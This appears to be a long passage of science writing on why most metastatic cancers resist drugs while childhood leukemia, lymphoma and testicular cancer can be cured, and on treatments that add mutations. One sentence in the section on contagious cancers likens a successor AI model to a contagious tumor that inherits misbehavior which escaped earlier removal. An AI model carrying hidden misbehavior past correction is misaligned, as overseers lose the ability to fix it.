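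Every cell in a dish also receives roughly the same dose, while drug, oxygen and nutrient levels vary within a tumor. Fibroblasts, which build connective tissue, can send survival signals to cancer cells, and immune cells may kill some of the cancer cells that survive the drug. Liang and colleagues therefore expect persisters in patients to show a range of states rather than fall cleanly into dividing and non-dividing groups.

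Some evidence from patients resembles the laboratory findings. Oren and colleagues analyzed gene activity in individual cells from 30 patients with EGFR-driven lung cancer. Genes for fatty acid metabolism and for responses to oxidative stress were more active in residual tumor than before treatment, and even more active once the cancer began growing again. Within the residual tumor, these genes were more active in dividing cells than in non-dividing cells. At least one of the two groups of genes became more active during treatment in 8 of 11 patients with melanoma and in half of the patients in a breast cancer group.

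Similar gene activity does not show that the residual cells would become sensitive again without the drug, or that they cause the relapse. Sharma and colleagues cited patients who responded to an EGFR inhibitor a second time after a break from treatment. This fits a reversible state, but the same could happen if sensitive cells had outgrown resistant mutants during the break. To find out, researchers would need to take living cells from residual tumors during treatment, test whether their tolerance fades without the drug, and compare them with the cells that later grow back.

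## Leukemia, lymphoma and testicular cancer: why some widespread cancers are cured

Resistance mutations and persister cells can each bring a cancer back, yet doctors regularly cure a few cancers that have spread throughout the body. One of these is acute lymphoblastic leukemia (ALL), a cancer of immature white blood cells and the most common cancer in children. Its cells mutate and vary like those of other cancers, and each of the first drugs against ALL failed when doctors gave it alone.

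### From single drugs to combinations

In the 1940s, untreated children with acute leukemia lived a median of 3.9 months from their first symptom, according to the James Lind Library's *Observations of unprecedented remissions following novel treatment for acute leukemia in children*. Between November 1947 and April 1948, the pathologist Sidney Farber and his colleague Louis Diamond gave 16 children aminopterin, which interferes with folic acid, a vitamin cells need to make DNA. *Dr. Sidney Farber (1903-1973)* reports that ten went into temporary remission. Remission means that the symptoms have gone and doctors can find no leukemia in the blood or bone marrow.

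More drugs followed, with similar results. *Treatment of Pediatric Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* (Hayashi, Makimoto and Yuza, 2024) reports that vincristine, a periwinkle extract, produced short remissions in about half of patients. Doctors already knew that drug combinations worked better than single drugs against tuberculosis, whose bacteria also vary genetically. *Drug Combination in Cancer Treatment* gives this as one reason for trying combinations in leukemia. In an early controlled trial, methotrexate and mercaptopurine together kept children in remission longer than either drug alone, but all the children eventually relapsed and died.

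In the 1960s, Emil Freireich and colleagues combined vincristine, methotrexate (then called amethopterin), mercaptopurine and prednisone at the highest doses patients could tolerate. This regimen, called VAMP, produced the first long-lasting remissions and some cures, according to Strobl, Gallaher and colleagues (2023) in *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support*.

### The brain and spinal fluid

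As remissions grew longer, many children whose bone marrow still looked healthy developed headaches, vomiting and seizures because leukemia was growing around the brain. The blood vessels there keep out most drugs, so leukemia cells in the spinal fluid had survived without any resistance mutation, just as a tumor cell can survive because it is too far from a blood vessel.

St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis worked on this problem in its Total Therapy studies, which Omar, Basiouny and colleagues (2022) review in *St. Jude Total Therapy studies from I to XVII*. The first three studies, which began in 1962, added radiation to the brain and spine, but the doses were too low to help. In Study III, 24 of 26 children went into remission, but half of the patients had their first relapse in the nervous system.

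Study IV left out the preventive radiation and compared full and half doses of the same drugs in 42 children. The marrow stayed clear for a median of 33 months on full doses and 16 months on half doses. But higher doses in the blood were evidently not enough to protect the brain, since leukemia reached the nervous system in 15 of the 21 children on full doses and 20 of the 21 on half doses.

In Study V, which began in 1967, researchers doubled the highest earlier radiation dose, aimed it only at the head, and added five injections of methotrexate into the spinal fluid. Of 35 children, 32 went into remission, and only three had their first relapse in the nervous system. About half the patients completed three years of treatment, stayed in remission afterwards and were eventually declared cured.

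Study V had also changed the drug schedule, so it could not show how much of the improvement came from treating the brain. Study VI tested this by assigning 94 children in remission either to immediate radiation of the brain and spine or to radiation only if leukemia appeared there. Leukemia appeared there in 4.4 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second. Once it had appeared, the same dose could no longer eliminate it.

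### Survival today

*Childhood leukaemia* reports that five-year survival for all childhood leukemias combined rose from 33 percent for children diagnosed in 1971–1975 to 79 percent for those diagnosed in 1996–2000. The estimated share cured rose from 25 percent in 1971–1975 to 68 percent in 1991–1995. *Advances in the Diagnosis and Treatment of Pediatric Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* (Inaba and Pui, 2021) reports that five-year survival for acute lymphoblastic leukemia alone now exceeds 90 percent in high-income countries. Survival is considerably lower in poorer countries, where more children die of side effects or stop treatment early.

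Much of this progress came from using old drugs better. Trials refined the doses and the order of treatment, and doctors learned to give more treatment to children at high risk of relapse, whom they identified partly by measuring how much leukemia remained after the first weeks. Still, *Leukemia Burden Impacts the Efficacy and Toxicity of Blinatumomab* reports a relapse rate of 15 to 20 percent after standard chemotherapy for the most common form, B-cell ALL, and only about half of the children who relapse survive long-term.

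Blinatumomab causes the patient's own T cells to kill the leukemia cells. One end of the molecule attaches to CD19, a protein on the surface of B cells, and the other to a T cell. *Blinatumomab in Standard-Risk B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia in Children* (2025) reports a randomized trial of 1,440 children with newly diagnosed B-cell ALL. After three years, 96.0 percent of those who received blinatumomab with chemotherapy were alive and free of disease, compared with 87.9 percent of those who received chemotherapy alone. Randomization ended early because the benefit was so clear. Relapses in the bone marrow became less common, but OncLive's *Blinatumomab Plus Chemo Increases DFS Rates in Standard-Risk Pediatric B-ALL* reports no significant effect on relapses in the nervous system.

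The drug also helps some children whose leukemia has come back after chemotherapy. *Blinatumomab consolidation in children with high-risk first-relapse B-cell precursor acute lymphoblastic leukemia* compared the drug with further chemotherapy in 111 patients. After five years, an estimated 57.8 percent of the blinatumomab group and 27.6 percent of the chemotherapy group had avoided another relapse or other serious event. T cells can evidently still kill most leukemia cells that survive chemotherapy.

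### The log-kill rule

The high doses of the 1960s had a mathematical justification. In 1964, Howard Skipper, Frank Schabel and William Wilcox reported that a given dose of chemotherapy killed the same fraction of the leukemia cells in mice, however many there were. A dose that reduces a billion cells to a million will also reduce a million to a thousand. Researchers call this the log-kill rule, because each dose lowers the logarithm of the cell number by a fixed amount. Killing 90 percent of the cells is one log-kill, and killing 99.9 percent is three.

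Suppose, as an invented example, that a child has a trillion leukemia cells (10¹²), each round of treatment achieves three log-kills, and the survivors multiply tenfold before the next round. The number falls by a factor of 100 from one round to the next:

| After round | Leukemia cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.1 |

The last figure is an average, so about nine in ten such children would have no leukemia cells left. The child might be in remission after the second round, but stopping then would leave ten million cells to grow back. This is why the St. Jude doctors kept treating for years after the leukemia had become undetectable.

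Under this rule, the size of each dose also matters. As Strobl and colleagues describe, Skipper's team cured more mice with one large dose than with small daily doses, even though the daily doses contained more of the drug in total. But the rule assumes that every cell is equally sensitive. If one cell in a million is fully resistant, the child in the example starts with a million resistant cells that no number of rounds will remove.

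### Goldie and Coldman

James Goldie and Andrew Coldman added resistant cells to the calculation in 1979. In the simplest form of their model, no cells die before treatment, so a tumor of N cells has gone through N − 1 divisions. If each division produces a resistant cell with probability α, the chance that the tumor contains none is

P = e^(−α(N − 1))

If α is one in a million, a tumor of 100,000 cells has a 90 percent chance of containing no resistant cell. At a million cells, the chance is 37 percent, and at ten million it is about 0.005 percent. A tumor can therefore go from probably curable with that drug to almost certainly incurable with it in fewer than seven doublings, while it is still too small to see on a scan.

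Goldie and Coldman concluded that doctors should start treatment as early as possible and give several drugs at once. If side effects made it impossible to give the drugs together, they thought doctors should alternate them rapidly, before cells resistant to one drug could multiply and acquire resistance to another.

The clinical evidence for this advice is mixed. Early studies of breast cancer found that patients relapsed sooner if they started chemotherapy long after surgery, but Strobl and colleagues note that the effect shrank in larger studies. They take this as a sign that resistance evolves in more complicated ways than the model assumes.

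### Two drugs and one shared mutation

Bozic and colleagues, whose formula for resistance to one drug also applies to colorectal cancer, extended it to two. Let n₁ be the number of mutations that defeat only the first drug, n₂ the number that defeat only the second, and n₁₂ the number that defeat both. When n₁₂ is zero, a cell needs two separate mutations to survive, and the expected number of such cells in a tumor of M cells is

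X ≈ M × n₁ × n₂ × μ², where μ = (u/s) × ln(Ms)

As before, u is the mutation rate and s the probability that a cell's line of descendants never dies out. If even one mutation defeats both drugs, that route is far more common than the two-step one, and

X ≈ M × n₁₂ × μ

The team took its growth rates from melanoma patients, whose cells divide about 0.14 times a day and die at a rate of 0.13 a day. With a mutation rate of one in a billion, s is 0.071, and for a metastasis of a billion cells μ is about 2.53 × 10⁻⁷. If 50 mutations can defeat each drug, the formulas give:

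| Treatment | Calculation | Expected resistant cells |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 10⁹ × 50 × μ | 12,700 |
| Two drugs, no shared mutation | 10⁹ × 50 × 50 × μ² | 0.16 |
| Two drugs, one shared mutation | 10⁹ × 1 × μ | 250 |

Adding the second drug reduces the expected number of resistant cells almost 80,000-fold, but one shared mutation brings back about 250 of them.

Such a metastasis still has some chance of a cure, because most new clones die out at random. On average, it will have produced one cross-resistant clone that survives (10⁹ × 10⁻⁹), and cells that divide before the drugs kill them add about 0.33 more. The chance that there is no surviving clone is e^−1.33, or 26 percent. For a metastasis of ten billion cells, the same calculation gives a chance of about two in a million.

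The team then applied the model to 22 patients with metastatic pancreatic, colorectal or skin cancer, who had between 0.9 billion and 260 billion tumor cells each. In the model, a single drug failed in every patient. If one mutation could cause resistance to both drugs, a two-drug combination had practically no chance of curing 19 of the patients, and at best a one-in-three chance of curing the patient with the fewest tumor cells. If no single mutation could do so, the combination's risk of failure ranged from 0.1 to 28 percent.

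The timing of treatment mattered just as much. When the two drugs had no escape mutation in common, giving them together eliminated more than 99 percent of billion-cell metastases, while giving them one after the other never worked. By the time the first drug fails, every cell in the regrown metastasis resists it, and thousands already resist the second drug too.

The model leaves out persister cells. Either these cells or shared escape mutations could explain why the combination in FLAURA2 showed no sign of a cure.

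### Cross-resistance in R-CHOP

For decades, doctors had little direct evidence that the drugs in a curative combination really had separate escape routes. Palmer, Chidley and Sorger (2019), in *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing*, looked for it in R-CHOP, which often cures diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer of white blood cells. R-CHOP consists of:

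- rituximab, an antibody against CD20, a protein on B cells
- cyclophosphamide, which links the two strands of DNA together
- doxorubicin, which blocks an enzyme that untangles DNA (the H stands for hydroxydaunomycin, its other name)
- vincristine, which stops cells from separating their chromosomes (the O comes from the brand name Oncovin)
- prednisone, a steroid

A combination might work because the drugs strengthen one another, which pharmacologists call synergy. To test this, the team treated lymphoma cells with the drugs for 72 hours, alone and together, and measured the fraction that died. If one drug leaves 10 percent of the cells alive and another leaves 20 percent, the two together should leave 2 percent if they act independently, and fewer if they are synergistic. The team tried all 26 possible combinations in three cell lines and found no significant synergy. Cyclophosphamide and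 doxorubicin weakened vincristine, probably because cells whose DNA they damage stop before the stage of division at which vincristine kills them.

To measure cross-resistance, the researchers exposed lymphoma cells to a chemical that causes mutations and gave a million of them individual DNA barcodes. They let the cells multiply, divided them among separate cultures and treated each culture with only one drug. A clone counted as resistant if its barcode became at least ten times as common, averaged over three cultures. The researchers could then see which barcodes had passed this threshold with more than one drug:

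| Resistant to | Clones out of a million |
|---|---|
| One particular drug | 2,000 to 13,000 |
| Two particular drugs | 30 to 300 |
| Three particular drugs | 1 to 10 |
| Rituximab, cyclophosphamide, doxorubicin and vincristine | 0 |

Some overlap will occur by chance. If 13,000 clones resist one drug and 2,000 resist another, about 26 should resist both. The team scored overlap on a scale from 0 (the amount expected by chance) to 1 (the maximum possible). Pairs of different drugs averaged 0.016. Two experiments that both used only vincristine scored 0.69 when compared with each other, so the method could detect overlap where it existed.

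The researchers also altered the activity of nearly every gene, one at a time. Turning down a single gene never made lymphoma cells resistant to all four drugs. For technical reasons, the researchers turned genes up in a leukemia line instead, and tested only three of the drugs, leaving out rituximab. Four genes, when turned up, protected cells from all three. Two of these genes help cells make glutathione, which neutralizes toxic substances.

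Such genes look like the shared resistance that removes the benefit in Bozic's model, but that model treats a cell as either fully resistant or certain to die. A cell with extra glutathione may only be harder to kill, and rituximab attacks it in an unrelated way. Palmer and colleagues therefore measure drug effects in log-kills, which add up when cells resist each drug in a different way. A patient often has more than ten billion lymphoma cells at diagnosis, so the five drugs would have to contribute an average of two or three log-kills each.

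These experiments only partly reproduced how the drugs work in patients. Prednisone's active form slowed the cells but did not kill them, although it does kill lymphoma in patients, and rituximab could act in only one of the ways it normally does. The resistance rates in a dish also depend on the dose and are a poor guide to the rates in a patient. The low overlap is more informative, because it appeared both with random mutations and with deliberate changes to single genes.

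### Testicular cancer and the readiness to die

Cisplatin damages DNA much as cyclophosphamide does. Cisplatin-based combinations raised five-year survival in testicular cancer from less than 10 percent to more than 80 percent, even for men whose cancer had spread, according to *Mechanisms of cisplatin sensitivity and resistance in testicular germ cell tumors*. Doctors also use cisplatin against lung and bladder cancer, but it seldom cures those once they have spread, so the drug alone cannot explain the difference in cure rates.

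A cell with damaged DNA can stop dividing and repair the damage, or destroy itself through apoptosis. The protein p53, encoded by the gene TP53, helps determine which happens. Many cancers have lost p53 through mutation, but *The Role of TP53 in Cisplatin Resistance* reports that this is rare in untreated germ cell tumors, the group that includes most testicular cancers. These tumors also contain large amounts of PUMA and NOXA, two proteins that promote apoptosis, and often little p21, which pauses division and allows time for repair. This balance probably comes from the embryonic germ cells in which the tumors originate. Those cells resemble embryonic stem cells, which react to DNA damage in a similar way.

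*Strong apoptotic response of testis tumor cells following cisplatin treatment* compared testicular cancer cells with bladder cancer cells that resist cisplatin. The drug increased p53 only in the testicular cells, while only the bladder cells made Bcl-2, a protein that blocks apoptosis. Reducing p53 in the testicular cells made them more resistant.

The cells that could regrow the tumor share this weakness. *p53 Hypersensitivity Is the Predominant Mechanism of the Unique Responsiveness* describes embryonal carcinoma cells as the stem cells of many testicular tumors, and several embryonal carcinoma cell lines are hypersensitive to DNA damage. Their sensitivity matters because a drug that spared the stem cells could shrink the tumor without curing it.

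Researchers still disagree about how much of this p53 explains. *Molecular portrait of cisplatin induced response in human testis cancer cell lines* notes conflicting findings. Limited DNA repair may also matter. Burger, Nooter and colleagues (1998), in *Expression of p53, Bcl-2 and Bax in cisplatin-induced apoptosis*, tested four testicular cancer cell lines and found that one resisted cisplatin even at high concentrations. In patients, 15 to 20 percent of testicular cancers do not respond adequately to treatment, and cancers that return late are rarely curable.

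### Which explanation fits best

Lymphoma patients often have more than ten billion cancer cells at diagnosis, as many as some patients with solid tumors in Bozic's study, so a small number of cells cannot be the main reason for these cures. The number of cells does matter within a single disease, however. Children with more leukemia cells at diagnosis relapse more often, and radiation prevented leukemia in the brain but could not remove it once it had grown.

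The number of cells that can keep dividing indefinitely may be small. Bozic and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1 percent of cancer cells can do this, resistance is about a thousandth as likely as if all of them could. They suggest this helps explain imatinib's success in chronic myeloid leukemia. In solid tumors, the share of such cells is usually above 5 percent and sometimes close to 100 percent.

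Combining drugs that cancer cells resist in different ways multiplies their effect if each drug already works well. Different resistance mechanisms are not enough for a cure, since doctors have also given cyclophosphamide and doxorubicin together for metastatic breast cancer and rarely cured it. They are not always necessary either, because methotrexate alone cured choriocarcinoma, a rare cancer of placental tissue, in the 1950s.

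Nobody knows whether chemotherapy has to kill every cancer cell, because the immune system may kill the last ones in some patients. Choriocarcinoma carries some of the father's genes, so a woman's immune system may recognize it as foreign. But R-CHOP often works in people with AIDS, whose immune systems are badly weakened, so it probably does not depend on T cells. Blinatumomab works through T cells, but most children with ALL were already being cured without it.

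Cell type explains more than any other factor why some widespread cancers are cured. It accounts for cisplatin's very different results in testicular and bladder cancer. It also matters for drug combinations, because adding up log-kills is worthwhile only when each drug has a high kill rate. But cell type doesn't fully explain cures. More than 75 percent of adults with ALL have no detectable disease after four to six weeks of chemotherapy, but only about 30 percent are cured.

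### Why the recipe failed in most solid tumors

A combination of drugs falls short of a cure when each drug kills a smaller fraction of the cells. Five drugs that each kill 90 percent achieve five log-kills, which would leave 100,000 of ten billion cells alive. In 1977, Larry Norton and Richard Simon pointed to one reason a drug may kill a smaller fraction. Chemotherapy mainly kills dividing cells, and the share of dividing cells in a solid tumor changes with its size, so the same dose does not always kill the same fraction.

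Side effects soon limit how far doctors can raise doses or add drugs. The drugs in R-CHOP mostly harm different healthy tissues, so doctors can give each one at nearly its full dose. ProMACE-CytaBOM, a seven-drug lymphoma regimen, was no better than the four-drug regimen CHOP, and Palmer and colleagues suggest that overlapping side effects may have forced doctors to reduce or delay doses.

Targeted drugs are often easier to tolerate, but cancer cells may resist several of them in the same way. Some cells make pumps that expel many unrelated drugs, and some growth factors protect cells from several kinase inhibitors at once. Doctors have also tended to give targeted drugs one after another, which in Bozic's model rules out a cure.

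Drug combinations work better against solid tumors when few cancer cells remain. Chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery can prevent some relapses, and in one trial, giving it every two weeks instead of every three lowered the yearly risk of recurrence by 26 percent. Norton and Simon had argued for treating the remaining cells this intensively.

### Each tumor starts from scratch

Doctors can treat one patient's cancer aggressively without making the drug less useful for others, because resistance that evolves in one patient's cancer isn't passed on to the next patient's. *Short- and long-term evolution in our arms race with cancer* (Rosenheim, 2018) argues that this gives medicine a lasting advantage. Bacteria and crop pests pass their resistance on, so antibiotics and pesticides gradually lose their effect. A tumor's resistance disappears when the patient dies or is cured, while doctors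 keep what they have learned.

The history of childhood leukemia supports him. Vincristine, methotrexate and mercaptopurine are still central to treatment after more than half a century, and results have improved as doctors have learned to combine them. Such long and heavy use of antibiotics would probably have produced widespread resistance.

His conclusion that the war on cancer is winnable goes further than this evidence. Although each tumor starts from scratch, a large population of cells can evolve the same resistance again, as many lung cancers did with the T790M mutation. Accumulated knowledge helps only if it eventually includes a treatment that such a population cannot readily escape.

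Rosenheim also describes exceptions. Viruses and other infectious agents cause roughly 15 percent of human cancers, and they can evolve from one patient to the next. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, the cancer cells themselves are contagious, so any resistance they evolved could spread with them. A successor AI model built from its predecessor's parameters or training data would resemble these contagious cancers more than an ordinary tumor, because it could inherit any misbehavior that had escaped earlier attempts at removal.

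## Brain tumors, leukemia and treatment that adds mutations

Many of the drugs that cure childhood leukemia damage DNA or interfere with its copying. A cell that survives may carry new mutations, one of which may protect it from later doses. In the models of Goldie and Coldman and of Bozic, treatment does not change the mutation rate. Russo and colleagues found that colorectal cancer cells mutate faster under targeted drugs, but nobody knows how often this causes relapse in patients. Brain tumors and leukemia offer better evidence, because some of the drugs used against them cause recognizable patterns of mutation.

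### Creating mutants and selecting them

A drug can create mutations, select mutants that already exist, or do both:

| Effect of treatment | Before treatment | During treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Creates mutations | No cell has the mutation | The drug causes new mutations, most of which don't help the cell |
| Selects existing mutants | A few cells have the mutation | The mutants' share rises, but cells mutate no faster than usual |
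| Does both | Some cells may already have a protective mutation | Protected cells multiply and gain further mutations from the drug |

In each case, doctors may find a mutation at relapse that they did not see at diagnosis, so the effects are easy to confuse. For example, some patients develop acute myeloid leukemia, often with a TP53 mutation, years after chemotherapy for another cancer. Because chemotherapy damages DNA, the drugs seemed likely to have caused the mutation.

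In 2015 Terrence Wong and colleagues reported evidence against this. The second leukemias had about as many mutations as acute myeloid leukemias in people who had never received chemotherapy. In some patients, a few blood cells already had the TP53 mutation later found in their leukemia before the first dose, so in these patients the drugs had mainly selected existing mutants. The team also found small TP53-mutant clones in healthy older people. In mice with a mixture of normal blood stem cells and stem cells lacking one copy of TP53, chemotherapy made the cells lacking a copy more common. These cells make less p53, so they are more likely to survive DNA damage and keep dividing.

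Treatment can also cause TP53 mutations. Some second leukemias in children who took thiopurines, a group of leukemia drugs, have TP53 mutations of the kind those drugs cause. A blood test before chemotherapy could in principle find an existing mutant clone, but not a mutation that the drugs have yet to cause.

### How temozolomide kills cells and mutates survivors

Temozolomide is a standard drug for gliomas, a group of brain tumors that includes glioblastoma. *The Temozolomide Mutational Signature* describes how it works:

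1. The drug attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to DNA. About 5 percent of the damage is at a position on guanine (G) known as O6, and this small share causes most of the mutations.
2. An enzyme called MGMT can remove the tag. In many gliomas the MGMT gene is switched off, so the tag stays.
3. When the cell copies its DNA, the tagged G pairs with thymine (T) instead of its usual partner, cytosine (C).
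4. A group of proteins called the mismatch repair system detects the wrong pair and removes the T. But the tagged G is still there, so the cell inserts another T, and the cycle starts again. Eventually the DNA breaks and the cell dies.

Temozolomide therefore depends on the cell's own repair system to kill the cell. A cell that has lost mismatch repair, for example through a mutation in the gene MSH6, does not try to repair the wrong pair and survives. At the next division the T pairs with adenine (A), so the original G–C pair becomes an A–T pair. Further doses add more such mutations while killing few of these cells.

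Researchers can recognize the result by its mutational signature, the pattern of which DNA letters change and which letters are next to them. Signature 11, which is linked to temozolomide, consists almost entirely of C changing to T, or G to A when read from the opposite strand.

### Gliomas before and after treatment

Johnson, Mazor and colleagues (2014), in *Mutational Analysis Reveals the Origin and Therapy-Driven Evolution of Recurrent Glioma*, compared 23 slow-growing gliomas with the tumors that grew back in the same patients up to 11 years later. Ten of the patients had received temozolomide, and in six of them the new tumor was hypermutated, with between 31.9 and 90.9 mutations per million letters of DNA, compared with 0.2 to 4.5 in the original tumors and most of the other recurrences. In the hypermutated tumors, 97 percent of the mutations were C-to-T changes. By comparing how often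 these changes occurred before and after treatment, the team estimated that temozolomide had caused more than 98.7 percent of them.

All six hypermutated tumors had progressed to glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade. Each had temozolomide-type mutations in two groups of genes that control cell growth, and extra samples from four of the original tumors showed no sign of these mutations. In one patient, a mutation that permanently activates the growth-signaling protein mTOR was present in only part of the first recurrence. Cells in that part were dividing faster, and they later seeded a second recurrence elsewhere in the brain. But some tumors without hypermutation also progressed to glioblastoma, through other changes in the same groups of genes, so this progression does not require the drug. Six patients are also too few to show how much the drug raises the risk.

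A much larger study, *Mechanisms and therapeutic implications of hypermutation in gliomas* (Touat, Li and colleagues, 2020), explains why only some patients are affected. It analyzed 10,294 gliomas and found 558 that were hypermutated. Among tumors with detailed treatment records, 58 of 225 samples taken after temozolomide (26 percent) were hypermutated, compared with 2 percent of newly diagnosed tumors. Hypermutation was more common after more cycles of the drug, but radiation did not make it more likely. Signature 11 was present in 98 percent of the hypermutated tumors from treated patients.

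The most treatable tumors were the most likely to become hypermutated:

| Type of glioma | Share hypermutated after temozolomide |
|---|---|
| Oligodendroglioma | 59.5% |
| Astrocytoma with an IDH mutation | 30.2% |
| Glioblastoma with MGMT switched off | 23.1% |
| Glioblastoma with MGMT active | 5.6% |

Selection would produce this result, because a cell gains little by losing mismatch repair if MGMT removes the tags. When MGMT is missing, the drug kills most cells that still have mismatch repair, and those without it take over. The figures for glioblastoma vary, however, and the review *Recurrent Glioblastoma* reports that hypermutation generally occurs in less than 10 percent of recurrent cases.

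Touat and colleagues then tested whether temozolomide alone could produce the signature. They disabled MSH2 or MSH6, two mismatch repair genes, in glioma cells and treated the cells with the drug for a long time. These cells became hypermutated with signature 11, while treated cells with working mismatch repair did not. They also gave temozolomide to mice carrying a human glioblastoma until the tumors became resistant. Two resistant tumors shared an MSH6 mutation and three other changes, which suggests that both grew from one mutant clone that the drug had selected. One tumor had then gained 62 more mutations and the other 274, again with the temozolomide signature.

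The origin of the first mutation in a patient's mismatch repair genes is less clear. Some of these mutations match signature 11, so temozolomide probably caused them. Others could be ordinary copying errors in a few cells that the drug later selected. Sequencing one tumor after treatment usually cannot distinguish between these origins.

### Mutations as targets for the immune system

A mutation can change a protein enough for the immune system to recognize the cell as foreign. Tumors with many mutations therefore often respond to drugs that block PD-1, a molecule that restrains T cells. US regulators approved the PD-1 blocker pembrolizumab for cancers that lack mismatch repair, wherever in the body they start. So hypermutation after temozolomide might have made a resistant glioma vulnerable to these drugs.

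So far this has rarely happened. Touat and colleagues found 11 patients who had received a PD-1 blocker for a glioma without mismatch repair. The tumor kept growing in nine of them. Median survival among the 11 was about eight months, similar to the ten months of comparable patients whose gliomas were not hypermutated. Patients with hypermutated gliomas who received other drugs had a median survival of about 16 months, but the groups were small and doctors had not assigned the treatments at random.

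The timing of the mutations may be the reason. Colorectal cancers without mismatch repair usually lose it early, so the whole tumor shares many mutations and T cells can attack all of it. Treated gliomas lose it late, and each cell then collects its own mutations. When the team sequenced 28 single cells from one recurrent glioblastoma, only 13 were hypermutated. Temozolomide also mostly swaps single DNA letters. Inserting or deleting letters can garble a whole stretch of protein, which makes it easier to recognize. Few T cells enter gliomas, with or without mismatch repair. *“De novo replication repair deficient glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype” is a distinct glioblastoma subtype* separates gliomas that acquire hypermutation after temozolomide from those that have it from the start, and the second group may benefit from immunotherapy.

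In the ARETHUSA trial, researchers caused such mutations on purpose. They gave temozolomide to patients with metastatic colorectal cancer whose tumors had working mismatch repair but lacked MGMT, then gave pembrolizumab if the number of mutations rose enough. Results published in 2022 showed new mutations with the temozolomide signature, including in mismatch repair genes. In some patients who went on to pembrolizumab, the cancer stopped growing for a time. The trial had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much the added mutations contributed. The same mutations could also make the tumor more aggressive or resistant to other drugs.

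### Thiopurines and leukemia relapse

Mercaptopurine, an early leukemia drug, is a thiopurine. Thiopurines resemble guanine, and cells build them into their DNA, where they can cause the same fruitless cycle of mismatch repair that temozolomide causes. Children with ALL take thiopurines for many months to prevent relapse.

Li, Brady and colleagues (2019), in *Therapy-induced mutations drive the genomic landscape of relapsed acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, sequenced the whole genomes of leukemia cells from 103 Chinese children at diagnosis and again at relapse. They found two mutational signatures that were absent at diagnosis, and 27 percent of relapses had at least one of them. One was stronger in children who had taken thiopurines for longer before relapsing. It accounted for about 0.77 mutations per day, compared with 0.28 from the two processes that normally add mutations with age.

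To check whether thiopurines were the cause, the team first treated a leukemia cell line with rising doses for three months. The surviving clones shared 75 percent of their mutations. Random mutations caused by the drug would mostly differ between clones, so the experiment had mainly selected cells that were already resistant. The team then switched to non-cancerous breast cells and a dose low enough for the cells to keep dividing. Of the resulting mutations, 97 percent were unique to one clone, and their pattern closely matched the signature in the children.

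Some of these mutations made the leukemia resistant. For each mutation at relapse, the researchers used the changed DNA letter and its neighbors to calculate which process in that child's cells had most likely caused it. One of the two new signatures was the most likely cause of 18 of the 39 mutations in four resistance genes. Thiopurines probably caused five mutations that disabled TP53, with estimated probabilities of 72 to 98.5 percent. When the team put one of these five into leukemia cells, the cells became resistant to idarubicin and vincristine, two drugs that work differently from thiopurines. A drug can therefore cause mutations that make leukemia resistant to other drugs in the same combination.

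Many relapses had other origins. The team estimated that a single resistant cell present at diagnosis would cause a relapse within about 7 to 12 months in nearly all children, depending on how fast it divided. Relapses in the first nine months fit the explanation that resistant cells were already present at diagnosis. Only 17 percent of them had new mutations in a set of 12 resistance genes, and none had the new signatures. Of the relapses between nine months and three years, 65 percent had such mutations. Li and colleagues think some cells in many of these children survived the first months without full resistance and acquired it during later treatment. Of the relapses after more than three years, 32 percent had such mutations, perhaps because surviving cells had begun to grow again once treatment ended.

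Mutations can keep accumulating from one relapse to the next. *Mutational mechanisms in multiply relapsed pediatric acute lymphoblastic leukemia* studied 29 children with several relapses and found that in 22 of them, the number of mutations rose with every new relapse. Thiopurine damage was one of several causes.

### Targeted drugs and APOBEC3A

Targeted drugs such as osimertinib can switch on APOBEC3A, an enzyme that damages DNA, though the drugs do not damage DNA directly. APOBEC3A belongs to a family of enzymes that defend cells against viruses by altering the letter C in viral genetic material. It can also alter the cell's own DNA, mostly by changing a C that follows a T into a T or G.

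In *Therapy-induced APOBEC3A drives evolution of persistent cancer cells*, Isozaki, Sakhtemani and colleagues (2023) treated 21 lung cancer cell lines, each with its matching targeted drug. Activity of the APOBEC3A gene rose more than fourfold in 17 of them. In PC9 cells, it returned to normal when the team removed the drug. The team also compared the two kinds of T790M mutant that Hata and colleagues had described in PC9. Mutants that evolved from persister cells had many more APOBEC mutations than those that existed before treatment.

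To test whether the drug favored cells that already had APOBEC mutations, the team pooled 150 barcoded PC9 clones and treated three copies of the pool with gefitinib. The clones that survived as persisters had started with no more APOBEC mutations than the clones that died out. The clone that eventually took over each pool had gained new ones during treatment.

Deleting the APOBEC3A gene led to fewer new mutations in tumors treated with osimertinib in mice, and to fewer resistant PC9 clones over 12 weeks in the dish. But when the team treated an equal mix of cells with and without the gene, those without it had almost disappeared after four weeks. That is very little time for rare resistance mutations to have caused the difference, so the enzyme may also help persisters survive in some other way.

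In 17 of 24 patients whose tumors had become resistant to targeted drugs, APOBEC mutations made up more than a fifth of all mutations in at least one sample. Their share tended to rise with time on treatment. In one patient, every resistance mutation in the drug's target, ALK, was of the APOBEC type. However, the familiar EGFR mutations T790M and C797S occur at DNA sites that the enzyme rarely alters. The enzyme probably contributes to resistance in some patients without causing the most common mutations.

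Treatment does not account for all APOBEC activity either. *APOBEC3 mutagenesis drives therapy resistance in breast cancer* found APOBEC-type resistance mutations, but also found signs of APOBEC activity in samples taken before treatment.

### Whether withholding the drug would do better

In childhood leukemia, the harm appears small compared with the benefit. The 18 resistance mutations that Li and colleagues linked to treatment affected at most 18 of the 103 children who relapsed, or 17 percent. If 15 to 20 percent of children with ALL relapse after standard chemotherapy, that is about three in every hundred children treated. The estimate is rough, because it covers only four genes and combines different groups of patients, and some of those children might have relapsed anyway. The treatment cures most children with ALL, and thiopurines are a central part of it. One of the researchers suggested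 in Medical Xpress' *Chemotherapy sometimes set the stage for drug-resistant leukemia at relapse* (2019) that a different dose or schedule might prevent some of the resistance.

The balance is harder to judge in glioma. Touat and colleagues found that patients with hypermutated recurrences died sooner. In IDH-mutant astrocytoma, median survival from recurrence was 15.7 months with hypermutation and 21.5 months without it. In oligodendroglioma, it was 96.5 months with hypermutation and 137.2 months without it. After adjustment for other factors, the hazard ratio for death was 2.16 (1.38–3.38). In glioblastoma, the difference was not statistically significant.

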